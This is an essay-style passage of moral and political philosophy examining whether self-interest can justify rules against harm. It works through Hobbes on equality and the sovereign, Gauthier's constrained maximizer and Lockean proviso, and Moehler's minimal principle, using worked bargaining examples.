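The claim that the weakest can kill the strongest is roughly true of individuals, since even a champion fighter has to eat and sleep, but it is often false of groups. Suppose a thousand armed landowners rule twenty thousand serfs. Any serf could poison a landowner, but the other landowners would hang him and perhaps burn his village. The risk of poison makes oppressing the serfs less attractive, but if the landowners still gain more from it than they would from equal restraint, the earlier calculation for unequal power favours continuing.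 Hobbes relies on alliances to make individuals equal, but an alliance also makes the landowners stronger than the serfs.

Hobbes recognises in chapter 17 that groups can be unequal. A small group is not safe, because a few extra men can decide the battle for the other side, which encourages it to attack. A larger group is safe only if its enemy has no advantage obvious enough to tempt him. Hobbes says that families once robbed one another as a trade and gained honour by it, and that cities and kingdoms now "justly" weaken their neighbours by force and secret plotting for their own security. No sovereign stands above them, so nothing in the derivation forbids a strong state from attacking a weak one when it thinks its safety requires this.

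Hobbes has two replies to doubts about equality. In chapter 14 he says that in the state of nature people discover who is stronger only by fighting. This may be true when two strangers meet, but the Athenians could compare their fleet with the Melians' forces. In chapter 15 he argues that even if nature has made people unequal, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so everyone should acknowledge everyone else as an equal. This reply is better, because it requires only that the weak insist on equal terms. But their insistence gives the strong a reason to compromise only if the weak can do serious damage, and the Athenians destroyed the Melians when they refused to submit.

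If the weak give in, Hobbes thinks they have to keep their word. A covenant made out of fear is valid in the state of nature, so a prisoner must pay his ransom, and a weaker prince must keep a disadvantageous peace unless some new cause for fear arises. Between unequal parties, then, the argument can lead to tribute rather than mutual restraint. In Chapter 30, *Of the Office of the Sovereign Representative*, Hobbes proposes sending the poor to colonize thinly populated countries. They must not exterminate the inhabitants but should force them to live closer together, which a rule against harm would also forbid.

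In chapter 31, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, Hobbes concedes that a man "of power irresistible" would have had no reason not to rule everyone as he saw fit. People set up a sovereign by agreement because none of them had such power. Hobbes uses this point to explain God's right to make even innocent people suffer. It also shows that his argument for mutual restraint depends on a balance of power.

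### The sovereign

Hobbes's solution also creates a sovereign with more power than anyone had in the state of nature. In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, he explains that the subjects make their covenant with one another and not with the sovereign, who therefore can't break it. Since the subjects have authorised everything the sovereign does, he can't do them an injustice, and they can't justly punish him. Hobbes admits that a sovereign can act wickedly, which he calls "iniquity". The sovereign has a duty to rule well, but he answers for it only to God.

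Hobbes thinks that if the sovereign had made promises to his subjects, nobody could settle a dispute about whether he had kept them, and people would go back to fighting. He also argues that ruling well is in the sovereign's own interest. In chapter 30 he says that the good of the sovereign and the good of the people "cannot be separated", because weak subjects make a weak sovereign. He warns that if powerful people can injure others without being punished, they become insolent and hated, and people may wreck the state to bring them down. In chapter 31 he calls rebellion the natural punishment for negligent rule.

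These are good reasons not to ruin the whole country, but they do little to protect any one subject. Suppose a merchant pays a king 2 pounds a year in tax, and the king values each year's tax at 0.9 times the previous year's. The merchant's future taxes are then worth 20 pounds to the king. If the merchant's property is worth 500 pounds, the king gains by killing him and taking it, unless this frightens enough other merchants into leaving or hiding their money. A king who persecutes a small and unpopular minority may not frighten anybody else.

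In chapter 19, reprinted in Toronto Metropolitan University's *Of Common-Wealth*, Hobbes says that rulers usually prefer their private interest when it conflicts with the public interest. He recommends monarchy because he thinks the two coincide under a monarchy, since a king's riches and power come from his subjects. But a king depends on his subjects as a group, so losing a few of them would do him little harm.

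The threat of rebellion also restrains a cruel ruler less than it seems to. Hobbes gives the sovereign control of the army, the courts and public teaching, and wants people to learn that they must never rebel. The better they learn this, the less a cruel ruler has to fear. Rebellion is dangerous for each person who joins, so Hobbes's own reply to the Foole gives most subjects a self-interested reason not to rebel.

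### Hampton's dilemma

The philosopher Jean Hampton argued that Hobbes can't explain both why people fight in the state of nature and how they manage to leave it. Whatever causes war before people agree to set up a sovereign will also cause them to break that agreement. If people fight because attacking one another is rational, breaking the agreement will be just as rational. If they fight because of passions such as pride, those passions will remain after they promise to obey. If the cause is mild enough to let people keep the agreement, it may also be too mild to have caused a war of all against all.

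The sovereign can't solve this problem by threatening punishment, because people have to create him before he can threaten anyone. Worsnip replies that the covenant to set up a sovereign is a special case, because it creates the conditions for its own enforcement. This is true once enough people obey. But a sovereign is only one man or a small assembly, and he needs soldiers and judges to carry out his orders. They need some reason to obey him before he has the power to punish them.

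Hobbes has the best chance of escaping the dilemma if distrust is the main cause of war. In the example with 3 for mutual restraint and 2 for attacking a peaceful neighbour, A keeps the peace if he thinks B is likely enough to do the same. An agreement to obey a certain ruler can then work even before there is any punishment, because it gives each person a reason to expect the others to obey. But people moved by competition, who gain by cheating even when everyone else obeys, will cheat until the sovereign is strong enough to punish them, and those who seek glory may fight even then. Hampton regarded vindictive glory-seeking as self-defeating, but Cohen is not convinced that it is always irrational. If someone values revenge more than his own life, a law of nature designed to keep him alive gives him little reason to hold back.

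Hobbes says a state can also begin when a conqueror spares his enemies on condition that they obey him. This avoids the dilemma, because the conqueror already has an army. But he is much stronger than the people he conquers, and their promise to obey doesn't give him a reason to treat them well.

### Whether Hobbes was an egoist

Scholars disagree about whether Hobbes was trying to derive morality from self-interest. Thomas Nagel argued in 1959 that what Hobbes calls moral obligation rests only on self-interest. S. A. Lloyd argued in 2009 that Hobbes's moral philosophy centers on the principle that people act against reason when they do what they would judge others unjustified in doing. On Lloyd's reading, the laws of nature serve the good of humanity, and following them may be bad for the person who does so.

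Worsnip takes a middle position. He thinks Hobbes recognises only self-interested reasons in the state of nature, including the reason to escape it by making a covenant. But on his reading, the covenant creates an obligation that holds even when breaking it would serve one's interests. Worsnip compares this to a man who plays a sport only for the glory of winning, but thinks that by agreeing to play he has taken on a duty not to cheat, even if nobody would know.

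Worsnip's best evidence is that Hobbes describes people as giving up a right when they make a covenant. If they were still free to break it whenever that benefited them, they would have given up nothing. Hobbes's reply to the Foole is evidence for the other side, because there he takes "against reason" to mean against a person's benefit. Worsnip answers that Hobbes was adopting the Foole's terms to persuade him.

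If Worsnip is right, Hobbes, unlike an ethical egoist, can say that a subject who secretly breaks his covenant does wrong even if he gains by it.

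## Gauthier on becoming someone who keeps agreements

Hobbes relied on a sovereign to punish people who break agreements. David Gauthier thought that self-interested people could have good reason to keep agreements even if nobody would punish a breach and the parties would never meet again. He set out his full theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), but he had already given the central argument in a simpler form in *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983). He had earlier thought that no such argument could work, writing in 1967 that a person who needs a non-moral reason to be moral cannot have one. In 1983 he told his audience that he had been wrong.

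Suppose two traders, A and B, meet at a well in the desert. Bandits work the road ahead but tend to leave pairs of travellers alone. But if A and B travel together, each has to sleep while the other is awake, and either could rob the other at night and disappear. For each trader, robbing a trusting companion is worth 1, travelling together honestly 2/3, travelling alone 1/3 because of the bandits, and being robbed by the companion 0. If both plan to rob, neither dares to sleep, and they do no better than if they had travelled alone.

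An egoist who finds B asleep does better by robbing her. B knows this, so she won't travel with an egoist, and he ends up alone with 1/3. He can reply that this is bad luck rather than bad judgement, since he did the best he could given B's refusal.

Gauthier takes this reply seriously. Suppose ten people can each pay $5 towards something that benefits them all, and each payment gives each of the ten a benefit worth $1. If they all pay, each is $5 better off. But a payer gets back only $1 of his own $5, so an egoist keeps his money whatever the others do, and nobody pays. The ten do badly as a group, yet none could have done better by paying. To convince an egoist that he has made a mistake, Gauthier has to show that he himself would do better as a different kind of person. Gauthier's answer is that an egoist makes the most of his opportunities but gets worse ones than some other people do.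 For example, a man B trusted would have had the opportunity to travel with her.

### The constrained maximizer

Gauthier calls the egoist a straightforward maximizer, someone who always chooses the act that benefits him most at that moment, given what others do. He thinks the egoist should become a constrained maximizer, who keeps fair agreements even when cheating would benefit him more.

In *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, Mintoff (1993) divides the book's long definition into two parts. A constrained maximizer is prepared to do her share of a joint plan if she would do no worse when everyone followed it than when everyone looked after himself, and if it would give her roughly what a fair bargain would. She actually does her share only if she expects to get more that way than if nobody cooperated, allowing for the chance that others will cheat. At the well, B will join A if she thinks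 the chance that he is honest is above 1/2, because a 1/2 chance of getting 2/3 is worth 1/3, which is what she would get alone.

A constrained maximizer isn't naive, but if she is certain that A is honest, she settles for a utility of 2/3 even when he is asleep beside his pack and she could get 1 by robbing him. Protecting her reputation isn't her reason. Gauthier argues that even a woman who knows she will face only one such choice in her life has reason to become a constrained maximizer, provided that people can read one another's dispositions.

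This improves on the argument from reciprocity, which relied on the chance that others would discover what A had done. Gauthier relies on the chance that they will discover beforehand what A is like. His argument therefore covers even a robbery that nobody could trace, because B had already made up her mind about A at the well. Glaucon predicted that a just man with the ring of Gyges would steal like anyone else. In a passage quoted in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky 2006), Gauthier replies that such a man merely saw the need for certain restrictions, whereas a truly just person's feelings move her to do what she recognises as just.

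A constrained maximizer restrains herself only toward the people with whom she cooperates. Two burglars of this kind will divide the takings fairly and stay silent when the police question them separately, which makes them more successful at burglary. Gauthier remarks that the rest of us may be thankful if there is no honour among thieves.

### When the disposition pays

Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning that they can judge one another's dispositions better than by guessing, but they make mistakes. Translucency falls between transparency, where everyone could see everyone else's disposition and cheats would never find a victim, and opacity, where nobody could tell an honest trader from a thief. The assumption is plausible, since faces, conversation and small acts of meanness give people some evidence. Gauthier adds that honest people have an incentive to become better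 judges and to make their own honesty easier to see.

The argument then depends on how well people can judge whether others will cooperate. Let the utility of cheating someone who trusts you be 1, of mutual cooperation *b*, of no cooperation *a*, and of trusting a cheat 0, with 1 > *b* > *a* > 0. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise get *a* each. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, the straightforward one exploits the other with probability *q*, and otherwise they get *a* each. Two straightforward maximizers always get *a* each.

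A constrained maximizer who meets someone at random can expect

*r*[*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*] + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*a* = *a* + *rp*(*b* − *a*) − (1 − *r*)*qa*

A straightforward maximizer can expect

*r*[*q* + (1 − *q*)*a*] + (1 − *r*)*a* = *a* + *rq*(1 − *a*)

The first is larger when *rp*(*b* − *a*) > *rq*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*)*qa*. Dividing both sides by *rq*(*b* − *a*) gives

*p*/*q* > (1 − *a*)/(*b* − *a*) + (1 − *r*)*a*/[*r*(*b* − *a*)]

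Gauthier states this condition in *Morals by Agreement*, writing *u*″ for *b* and *u*′ for *a*. The first term on the right is the ratio of what a cheat gains from a victim to what honest people gain from each other. The second reflects what honest people lose to cheats, and it grows as honest people become rarer. In the well example, *a* is 1/3 and *b* is 2/3, so the first term is 2 and the second is (1 − *r*)/*r*. If half the traders are constrained maximizers, the second term is 1, and *p* must be more than three times *q*.

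The earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) give somewhat easier conditions. Dividing them by 5 makes *a* 0.2 and *b* 0.6.

| Share of constrained maximizers | Value *p*/*q* must exceed at the well | Value *p*/*q* must exceed with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 11 | 6.5 |
| 1% | 101 | 51.5 |

Some results hold for any payoffs. If people can't tell honest traders from cheats at all, honest people trust both equally often, so *p* equals *q*. The condition then fails, because the first term is always greater than 1. If nobody mistakes a cheat for an honest person, *q* is 0 and constrained maximizers never do worse than straightforward ones.

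Between these extremes, the best disposition depends on how many of the neighbours are constrained maximizers. Suppose *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.15, a ratio of 4. The condition at the well then holds only if more than a third of traders are constrained maximizers. An egoist with these powers of judgement ought to become honest where 40% of people are honest and remain a cheat where 30% are. Where everyone else cheats, he would gain nothing by becoming honest and would lose 1/3 each time somebody fooled him, so, like Axelrod's lone cooperator, he has no self-interested reason to go first.

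The formula also treats *r* as fixed, but if everybody is deciding what sort of person to be, *r* depends on what they decide. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single actor entering a population of people who simply follow rules. When two rational actors face each other, both will choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

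Uzan-Milofsky points out that the argument also requires people to exclude the cheats they recognise, a condition Gauthier barely discusses. The calculation assumes they do, since a cheat whom others see through gets only *a*. This is reasonable for joint ventures, because B can refuse to travel with A, but she can't prevent him from burgling her house by refusing to cooperate with him. A burglar doesn't need his victim's trust, so Gauthier's argument gives him a reason to change only if other people, seeing what he is like, would withhold something he wants. It gives him no reason if he burgles strangers in a town where he has no other business, even if they could all see what he is like.

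### From having the disposition to acting on it

Suppose it is in A's interest to become a constrained maximizer, and he becomes one. B trusts him, they set out, and now she is asleep. Why is it rational for him to leave her goods alone?

In the book, Gauthier answers that dispositions are what we should judge by self-interest, and that an act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. Derek Parfit had already given a reason to doubt this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An armed robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while. The robber sees that threats no longer work on him and has reason to give up. Taking the drug is rational, but the crazy things the man does under its influence are still irrational. Parfit concludes that a person can have good reason to make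 himself act irrationally.

Carlsmith, who devised the case of Big and Little, has a milder example. Eccentric Ed offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose you, for the next four hours, to rip out a handful of your hair whenever someone enthusiastically shouts "Eureka!" You press the button and take the money home, where your roommate makes a breakthrough with her jigsaw puzzle and shouts the word. It was certainly rational to acquire the disposition, but Carlsmith is inclined to say that it isn't rational to pull out the hair.

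Gauthier could say that the well case is different. As Carlsmith notes, Ed pays for the press of a button and doesn't care what happens to the hair, whereas B agrees to travel with A only because she expects him to keep his hands off her goods. If she could read him perfectly, she would never travel with a man who was going to rob her, so it would be pointless to tell A, once they were traveling together, that he could do better by robbing her. But people are only translucent, so some men who will rob their companions are accepted anyway, and they get a payoff of 1.

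Gauthier later gave a different defence in a 1994 article, "Assure and Threaten". He argued that it is rational to carry out a plan as long as doing so leaves the agent better off than if he had never adopted it. A passes this test, because he gets 2/3 if he keeps faith with B and would have got 1/3 if he had never agreed to travel with her. The test also avoids an embarrassing consequence of Gauthier's earlier view. In a 1984 article on nuclear deterrence, he had argued that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it can be rational to retaliate after deterrence has failed, even though retaliation then does no good. On the later test it isn't, because someone who carries out a costly threat after it has failed is worse off than if he had never made it.

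Even so, under the later test he should pull out the hair, since he is better off rich with a sore scalp than if he had refused the money. Some people will accept that. The deeper difficulty is that the test compares A's situation with one that is no longer open to him. At night by the fire, he can choose only between 2/3 and 1, not the 1/3 he would have got alone.

Ethical egoism more or less by definition requires A to rob B, since that is best for A, even if A ought earlier to have become a man who wouldn't. Gauthier accepts this, and calls the choice to become a cooperator "the egoist's last act as an egoist". Someone might object that the cooperator is just a cleverer egoist, since he changed in order to do better for himself. Gauthier replies that a person's reason for giving up a principle doesn't make him a follower of it. If Gauthier's argument works, it gives ethical egoists a reason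 to stop being ethical egoists. A defender of egoism could apply the theory to dispositions instead of acts, as rule-egoists apply it to rules, but he would then have to call some acts right that are worse for the agent than the alternative.

Uzan-Milofsky raises a related doubt about why A would hold back. If he became honest only because he feared exclusion, he seems much like Hobbes's subject, who keeps his covenants because he fears punishment. She thinks Gauthier's best answer is that A has internalized the new way of reasoning, so he now looks for mutual gain. But she doubts that calculation alone could change him this way, because most people follow their own interest when they see it conflict with the mutual interest.

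### The skilled deceiver

A person who can pass for honest gets the benefits of honesty without having to keep agreements that it would be better for him to break. Gauthier doesn't deny that pretence may sometimes be the best policy. He says only that no argument can show that it always is, because other people may see through it or the strain of keeping it up may be too great. This is a fair reply to the claim that honesty is never in a person's interest, but deriving a rule for everybody from self-interest requires showing that pretence is never the best policy.

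The evidence on how well people read one another is mixed. In a 1993 study, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan found that people who had talked for half an hour could predict each other's choices in a single prisoner's dilemma better than chance. But people are poor at spotting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of about two hundred research reports in 2006 and found that judges correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

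If traders at the well were no better than this, each honest trader would believe another 61% of the time, and both would believe each other about 37% of the time. They would believe a cheat 53% of the time. The ratio of *p* to *q* would be about 0.7, but the condition requires a ratio above 2 even if nearly everyone is honest. This comparison is rather unfair to Gauthier, because most of the judges had little to go on and many of the lies were trivial. A trader choosing a companion could ask other people about him. But they could mostly tell her only how he has behaved in the past, so the argument would again depend on reputation, which Gauthier had hoped to do without.

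Averages also leave out differences between people. Suppose that ordinary traders are excellent judges, with *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1, and half of them are honest. An honest trader at the well can then expect about 0.47. A cheat who fools honest people with probability *x* can expect (1 + *x*)/3, so he does better than the honest trader if *x* is above 0.4. An average cheat, who fools one honest person in ten, therefore ought to reform, but one who fools half of them ought not to.

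The most awkward case for Gauthier is a man who cheats selectively. The solicitor, who robbed three confused clients in forty years, dealt honestly with everyone capable of judging him. Even if his perceptive partners had seen his whole character, including his readiness to rob people who can't protect themselves, they would have had no self-interested reason to avoid him, because he wouldn't have robbed them. He also needed little pretence, since his only victims noticed very little. So he did better than a constrained maximizer, and Gauthier's argument protects people roughly in proportion to how well they judge character. Gauthier could answer that few people can keep such an exception from spreading to the rest of their lives. Many people probably can't, but the solicitor did.

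Good judgement doesn't guarantee protection either. Suppose B is a pacifist who would share the road and her food with anyone, including a man she knew to be a thief. Gauthier's constrained maximizer would keep his agreements with her. But the reason to become a constrained maximizer was that other people's cooperation depends on his, and B's doesn't. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Peter Danielson therefore argued that a better strategy is to cooperate only with those who would otherwise withdraw their cooperation, and to exploit people who cooperate unconditionally. An egoist who follows Gauthier's reasoning consistently should therefore rob people like B while dealing honestly with those who are more suspicious.

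### The revision of 2013

Gauthier eventually gave up the idea that rational people are maximizers of any kind. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality*, Gauthier (2013) argues that rational people cooperate to bring about an agreed outcome, instead of each choosing his best reply to the others. The outcome should be Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Mutual harm in the prisoner's dilemma is not Pareto-optimal, since it gives each party 1 when both could have 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier changes what it means to act rationally on self-interest without adding any new motive. Browne (2017), in *Reason and Pareto‐Optimization*, describes the view as holding that rational action should aim at Pareto-optimal outcomes only sometimes.

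On the revised view, leaving B's goods alone is rational in itself, because it is A's part in an outcome that is better for both of them than travelling alone. A no longer needs to explain why he should do something irrational just because it was once rational to acquire the disposition to do it.

In *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's collected papers, Hurley considers this later work Gauthier's most significant. On Hurley's account, Gauthier finds it implausible that perfectly rational people could interact and still miss benefits that some of them could have had without making the others worse off. Gauthier also argues that both parties do better if they aim for an optimal outcome than if each looks for his best reply to the other.

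The last claim is true of the pair, but Gauthier himself had rejected this kind of argument in 1983, when he considered the suggestion that the egoist defeats his own purpose by ending up with less than someone who aims at Pareto-optimality. That everyone could gain doesn't show that any one person could have done better. The argument about dispositions was meant to fill that gap. If Gauthier sets it aside and declares that the cooperative act is rational, an egoist who could take B's goods can ask why he should care about being rational in that sense.

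Pareto-optimality doesn't rule out harm by itself, either. Suppose A harms B while B refrains, so that A gets 5 and B gets 0. This outcome is Pareto-optimal because any change that helped B would leave A worse off. Gauthier excludes it by requiring that cooperation leave each party better off than if nobody had cooperated, and that the parties share the gains fairly. B's protection comes mostly from these two requirements, which Gauthier has to defend separately.

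Jan Narveson has defended the general approach. He thinks self-interested people would accept only rules that bind everyone, and that anyone who claims the benefits of a rule while reserving the right to break it hasn't accepted it. This gives B good reason to reject A's terms if she knows he has reserved that right. But if she doesn't know, he still benefits from her restraint.

Michael Moehler complains that the revised theory moralizes rationality. Gauthier set out to show that people with no moral commitments have reason to accept moral rules, but he now builds a concern for mutual benefit into the definition of a rational person. Uzan-Milofsky had made a similar complaint about his earlier work, arguing that his "fully rational" agents, who pursue mutual advantage instead of their own, already have the impartiality he was supposed to derive.

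Gauthier can answer that maximizing is also an assumption, and that he has as much right to question it as economists have to adopt it. This seems fair as a point about the theory of rational choice, but it doesn't help with the derivation. An ethical egoist is committed to maximizing his own good, and an argument that starts by rejecting maximization gives him no reason to change his mind.

In his last essays, Gauthier seems to have moved further from the egoist's starting point. According to Hurley, he compares morality to friendship. Someone who helps a friend only for his own benefit isn't a true friend, and so misses what friendship has to offer. Similarly, Gauthier thinks the benefits of a moral life go only to people who keep their promises because they have promised. He still counts personal benefit as a reason for action and as a standard for judging practices such as promising,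 but unlike an egoist, he treats it as only one of several sources of reasons.

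## What self-interested bargainers would agree to

Gauthier's constrained maximizer keeps only agreements that give her roughly what a fair bargain would. So even if self-interested people ought to keep such agreements, Gauthier still has to say what a fair bargain is. He also has to show that it would include a rule protecting everyone equally from harm, because self-interested bargainers might agree to a rule that protects the strong better than the weak.

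Suppose two farmers, A and B, have neighbouring fields. If they share tools and water and leave each other's crops alone, they can produce 10 units of food a year between them. If they can't agree, each gets 2 from his own field. This payoff of 2 each is the baseline, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "no agreement position". Neither farmer will accept less than his baseline, so they are bargaining over the 6 extra units that cooperation produces.

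Gauthier divides the gains by a rule he calls minimax relative concession. Each party first claims the most he could get without pushing the other below the baseline. A claims 8, which would leave B with 2, and B also claims 8. They can't both have 8, so they have to make concessions. A person's relative concession is the amount he gives up, divided by the most he could have gained:

relative concession = (claim − what he gets) / (claim − baseline)

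If A gets *x* units and B gets the other 10 − *x*, A's relative concession is (8 − *x*)/6 and B's is (*x* − 2)/6. The rule picks the division that makes the larger of the two concessions as small as possible. If A got 6, he would concede a third of his possible gain and B would concede two-thirds. Moving food from A to B shrinks B's concession and increases A's until, at 5 units each, both farmers concede half.

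Gauthier argues that each bargainer wants as much as she can get but also wants a deal, so she will accept a concession that is reasonable compared with the other party's. In 2013 he stopped treating the problem as a bargain between maximizers and replaced this rule with one that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. A person's proportionate gain is the share of her possible gain that she receives. This share equals 1 minus her relative concession, so the new rule also gives each farmer 5.

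### Harm before the bargain

Suppose that A is stronger and has seized B's field before they bargain. A now gets 5 units from the combined land and B gets none, and this is their baseline. A can claim all 10 units, while B can claim only 5. If A receives *x* units, A's relative concession is (10 − *x*)/5 and B's is (*x* − 5)/5. These are equal when *x* is 7.5, so A gets 7.5 and B gets 2.5.

Each man has again conceded exactly half of his possible gain, so under the rule this bargain is just as reasonable as the equal one. But A gets 2.5 units more than he would have if he had never robbed B. If each man grows 5 units under the new agreement, B has to give A half his crop every year in return for A's promise to stop robbing him. A could demand this income only because he had robbed B.

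A can improve his bargain by harming B, even if the harm brings him nothing directly. In this example, each man ends up with 5 units plus half the difference between his baseline and the other's. If A burns B's food store, leaving A with a baseline of 2 and B with 0, A then gets 6 units and B gets 4. An ethical egoist who expects to bargain with a weaker neighbour therefore has a reason to harm him first.

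John Rawls called the principle behind such results "to each according to his threat advantage" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and denied that it was a conception of justice. The economist James Buchanan was more willing to accept it. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he starts from the distribution that conflict would produce. He allows that if people are unequal enough, their peace agreement may resemble a slave contract, in which the weak work for the strong and keep a little more than they need to survive.

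### The Lockean proviso

Gauthier tries to keep past harm out of the bargain with a condition he calls the Lockean proviso. John Locke held that people may take land from nature for themselves if they leave enough, and as good, for others. Gauthier's version forbids a person to better his own situation by worsening someone else's, unless he must to avoid worsening his own. A worsens B's situation if B would have been better off in A's absence. A man who pushes someone into deep water worsens her situation, but a man who walks past someone already drowning does not, since she would have drowned without him.

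Without A, B would have got 2 units from his field. A has therefore bettered himself by worsening B's situation, so the proviso requires them to bargain from a starting point of 2 units each, which gives each of them 5. The proviso cancels the advantage from burning the store in the same way.

The proviso is narrower than a rule against harm. If a man shares a lifeboat with a stranger and it can keep only one of them alive, the stranger's presence worsens his situation, so the exception seems to let him push the stranger out. The proviso may also permit some pollution. Suppose A dumps waste in a stream and kills B's fish. A would save just as much by dumping if B did not exist. If A's gain, like B's loss, is measured by the difference the other person's presence makes, then A has gained nothing from B, and the proviso doesn't forbid the dumping.

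### Whether coerced bargains last

Gauthier uses a story about masters and slaves to argue that self-interested people would accept the proviso. The masters pay for overseers and chains, and the slaves suffer beatings. Both groups would be better off if the masters gave up coercion and the slaves went on serving them voluntarily. But Gauthier thinks the slaves would have no reason to keep this bargain once they were free, because they agreed to it only to escape the coercion. A person who wants a lasting agreement should therefore not begin by coercing the other party.

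This is a good argument if the stronger party really gives up his power. Suppose A hands over his weapons as part of the deal that gives B 2.5 units. B can now take back his field and farm alone for 2. He does slightly better by keeping the agreement, but he can insist on a new one. Since each would now get 2 without a deal, B can expect a new agreement to give each of them 5, and A will accept because 5 is better for him than 2.

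But A can keep his weapons. If he can resume fighting whenever B stops paying, B gets 2.5 by paying and nothing by refusing, so B does better to pay. Keeping the weapons ready will cost A something, but as long as it costs less than 2.5 units a year, he does better than under the equal bargain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractarians rule out violence in making the agreement because the threatened party would be no better placed than in the state of nature, which leaves the agreement insecure. B's promise is worth little under these conditions, but A is relying on his weapons to make B pay.

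Gauthier also argues that people do better if they are disposed to comply only with roughly fair agreements, because someone who will accept any terms better than the baseline invites others to rob him. The farmers' numbers partly support this. If A knows that B will refuse an unfair bargain, seizing the field will bring A only 5 units, the same as he could have got from the equal bargain without a fight. A reputation for refusing unfair bargains can therefore protect B.

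B's plan to refuse unfair terms protects him only if A believes in it and can't gain too much without B's cooperation. If seizing the field would bring A 6 units, he will take it however stubborn B is. To carry out his plan, B then has to turn down a bargain that is better for him than nothing, as the Melians did when they refused to pay tribute and Athens destroyed them. Gauthier's own later test, that carrying out a plan must leave the agent better off than never having adopted it, counts against B's refusal. The plan has failed to deter A, and carrying it out leaves B with nothing, whereas without it he could have had a share of the gains.

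### Where the proviso comes from

If contractarians put no limits on how people reach the baseline, the bargain rewards past harm, but if they limit it with a moral rule, they assume some of the morality they hoped to derive. The proviso comes very close to a rule against harm, so if Gauthier simply assumed it, he would be giving B the protection the bargain was supposed to justify.

Gauthier can answer this objection when the parties are roughly equal. Each can expect the other to resist or retaliate, and both lose by fighting over the baseline before they bargain, so a prudent person would accept the proviso. But someone who can easily seize his neighbour's field, keep it and enforce the resulting bargain has no such reason to accept the proviso.

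Gauthier also asks people to follow terms they would have accepted in an imaginary bargain free of coercion. Ronald Dworkin argued in 1975 that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement at all. Gauthier treats the bargain as a thought experiment that shows what rationality requires, but whether rationality requires A to bargain from 2 and 2 is the point in dispute. In his 2013 essay, Gauthier added that living by principles we would have agreed to brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That ideal is attractive, but A may not care whether his relations with B are voluntary.

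Even the equal division from an equal baseline relies on the assumption that two parties in identical positions should get the same, which bargaining theorists call symmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that John Thrasher (2014) rejected the idea that such assumptions follow from rationality alone. He thought they were substantive constraints that contractarians have no right to use. Johanna Thoma (2015) defended a place for them in contractarian theory.

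Symmetry seems natural because neither farmer can give a reason for getting more that the other couldn't give too. But equally rational people can differ in how long they are prepared to wait for a deal. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two people take turns proposing a division, and each delay makes the prize worth less to them. If A values a unit in the next round at 0.9 of a unit now, B values it at 0.8, and A makes the first offer, A gets about 71% of the gains. In the farmers' case, A would end up with about 6.3 units and B with 3.7, even though their baselines are the same and neither has harmed the other. Gauthier can set patience aside as irrelevant to a fair bargain, but then he needs a reason that would persuade the more patient farmer.

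### Moehler's minimal principle

Michael Moehler, who complained that Gauthier had moralized rationality, asks for much less agreement. He thinks communities can live by whatever moral ideals their members share. His "weak principle of universalization" is for conflicts in which people share no such ideals, can't agree on an arbitrator and are prepared to fight. It lets each side pursue its interests on two conditions, which *Morals From Rationality Alone?* (Messina and Wiens 2020) quotes from his book *Minimal Morality*. The first is that the other side must be able to start from at least a minimum standard of living, if the goods in dispute allow it. The second is that, above that level, people get what they want "according to their relative bargaining power".

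Moehler bases the second condition on a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. The solution is the division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their baselines. In the farmers' case, it gives the same results as Gauthier's rule. Suppose a person needs 2 units a year to live. After A has seized the field, Moehler's principle raises B's baseline from 0 to 2. This leaves 3 units to divide, so A gets 6.5 and B gets 3.5.

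| What happens before the bargain | Baseline for A and B | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither harms the other | 2 and 2 | 5 and 5 |
| A burns B's store | 2 and 0 | 6 and 4 |
| A seizes B's field | 5 and 0 | 7.5 and 2.5 |
| A seizes B's field, and Moehler's principle applies | 5 and 2 | 6.5 and 3.5 |

If A burns B's store, Moehler's principle raises B's baseline back to 2, so A gains nothing from the fire. But seizing the field still leaves A 1.5 units better off than if he had left B alone. The principle limits how much a robber can demand from a victim he has made destitute, but it doesn't forbid the robbery or remove all the profit.

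Moehler supports his principle by imagining a prudent person, *homo prudens*, who values her life and the benefits of lasting peace more than getting her way in any one conflict. She has to choose a principle for all future conflicts, and since people are roughly equal by nature, she must expect to be the stronger party in some and the weaker in others. Moehler thinks she would want shares to reflect bargaining power, because strong people will always press their advantage and a principle that ignored this would not keep the peace. She would also want the minimum, because people who can't meet their basic needs have an incentive to use violence.

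This gives a strong person a self-interested reason to protect the weak, as long as he might be weak himself next time. Someone who expects to be the stronger farmer half the time would average 5 units with or without the minimum, so even a modest fear of being left with very little would make him want the minimum. But a landowner who expects to be stronger in nine conflicts out of ten would average 7 units without the minimum and 6.2 with it. He should accept Moehler's terms only if he greatly fears being the weaker party in the tenth conflict, or fears that his victims will rebel.

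Messina and Wiens doubt that Moehler's principle follows even for the kind of people he describes. They turn his informal argument into a repeated game between two players, Rowan and Collins, who must settle on the same principle or fight. As they read him, the players have only three options: give Rowan everything, give Collins everything, or follow Moehler's principle.

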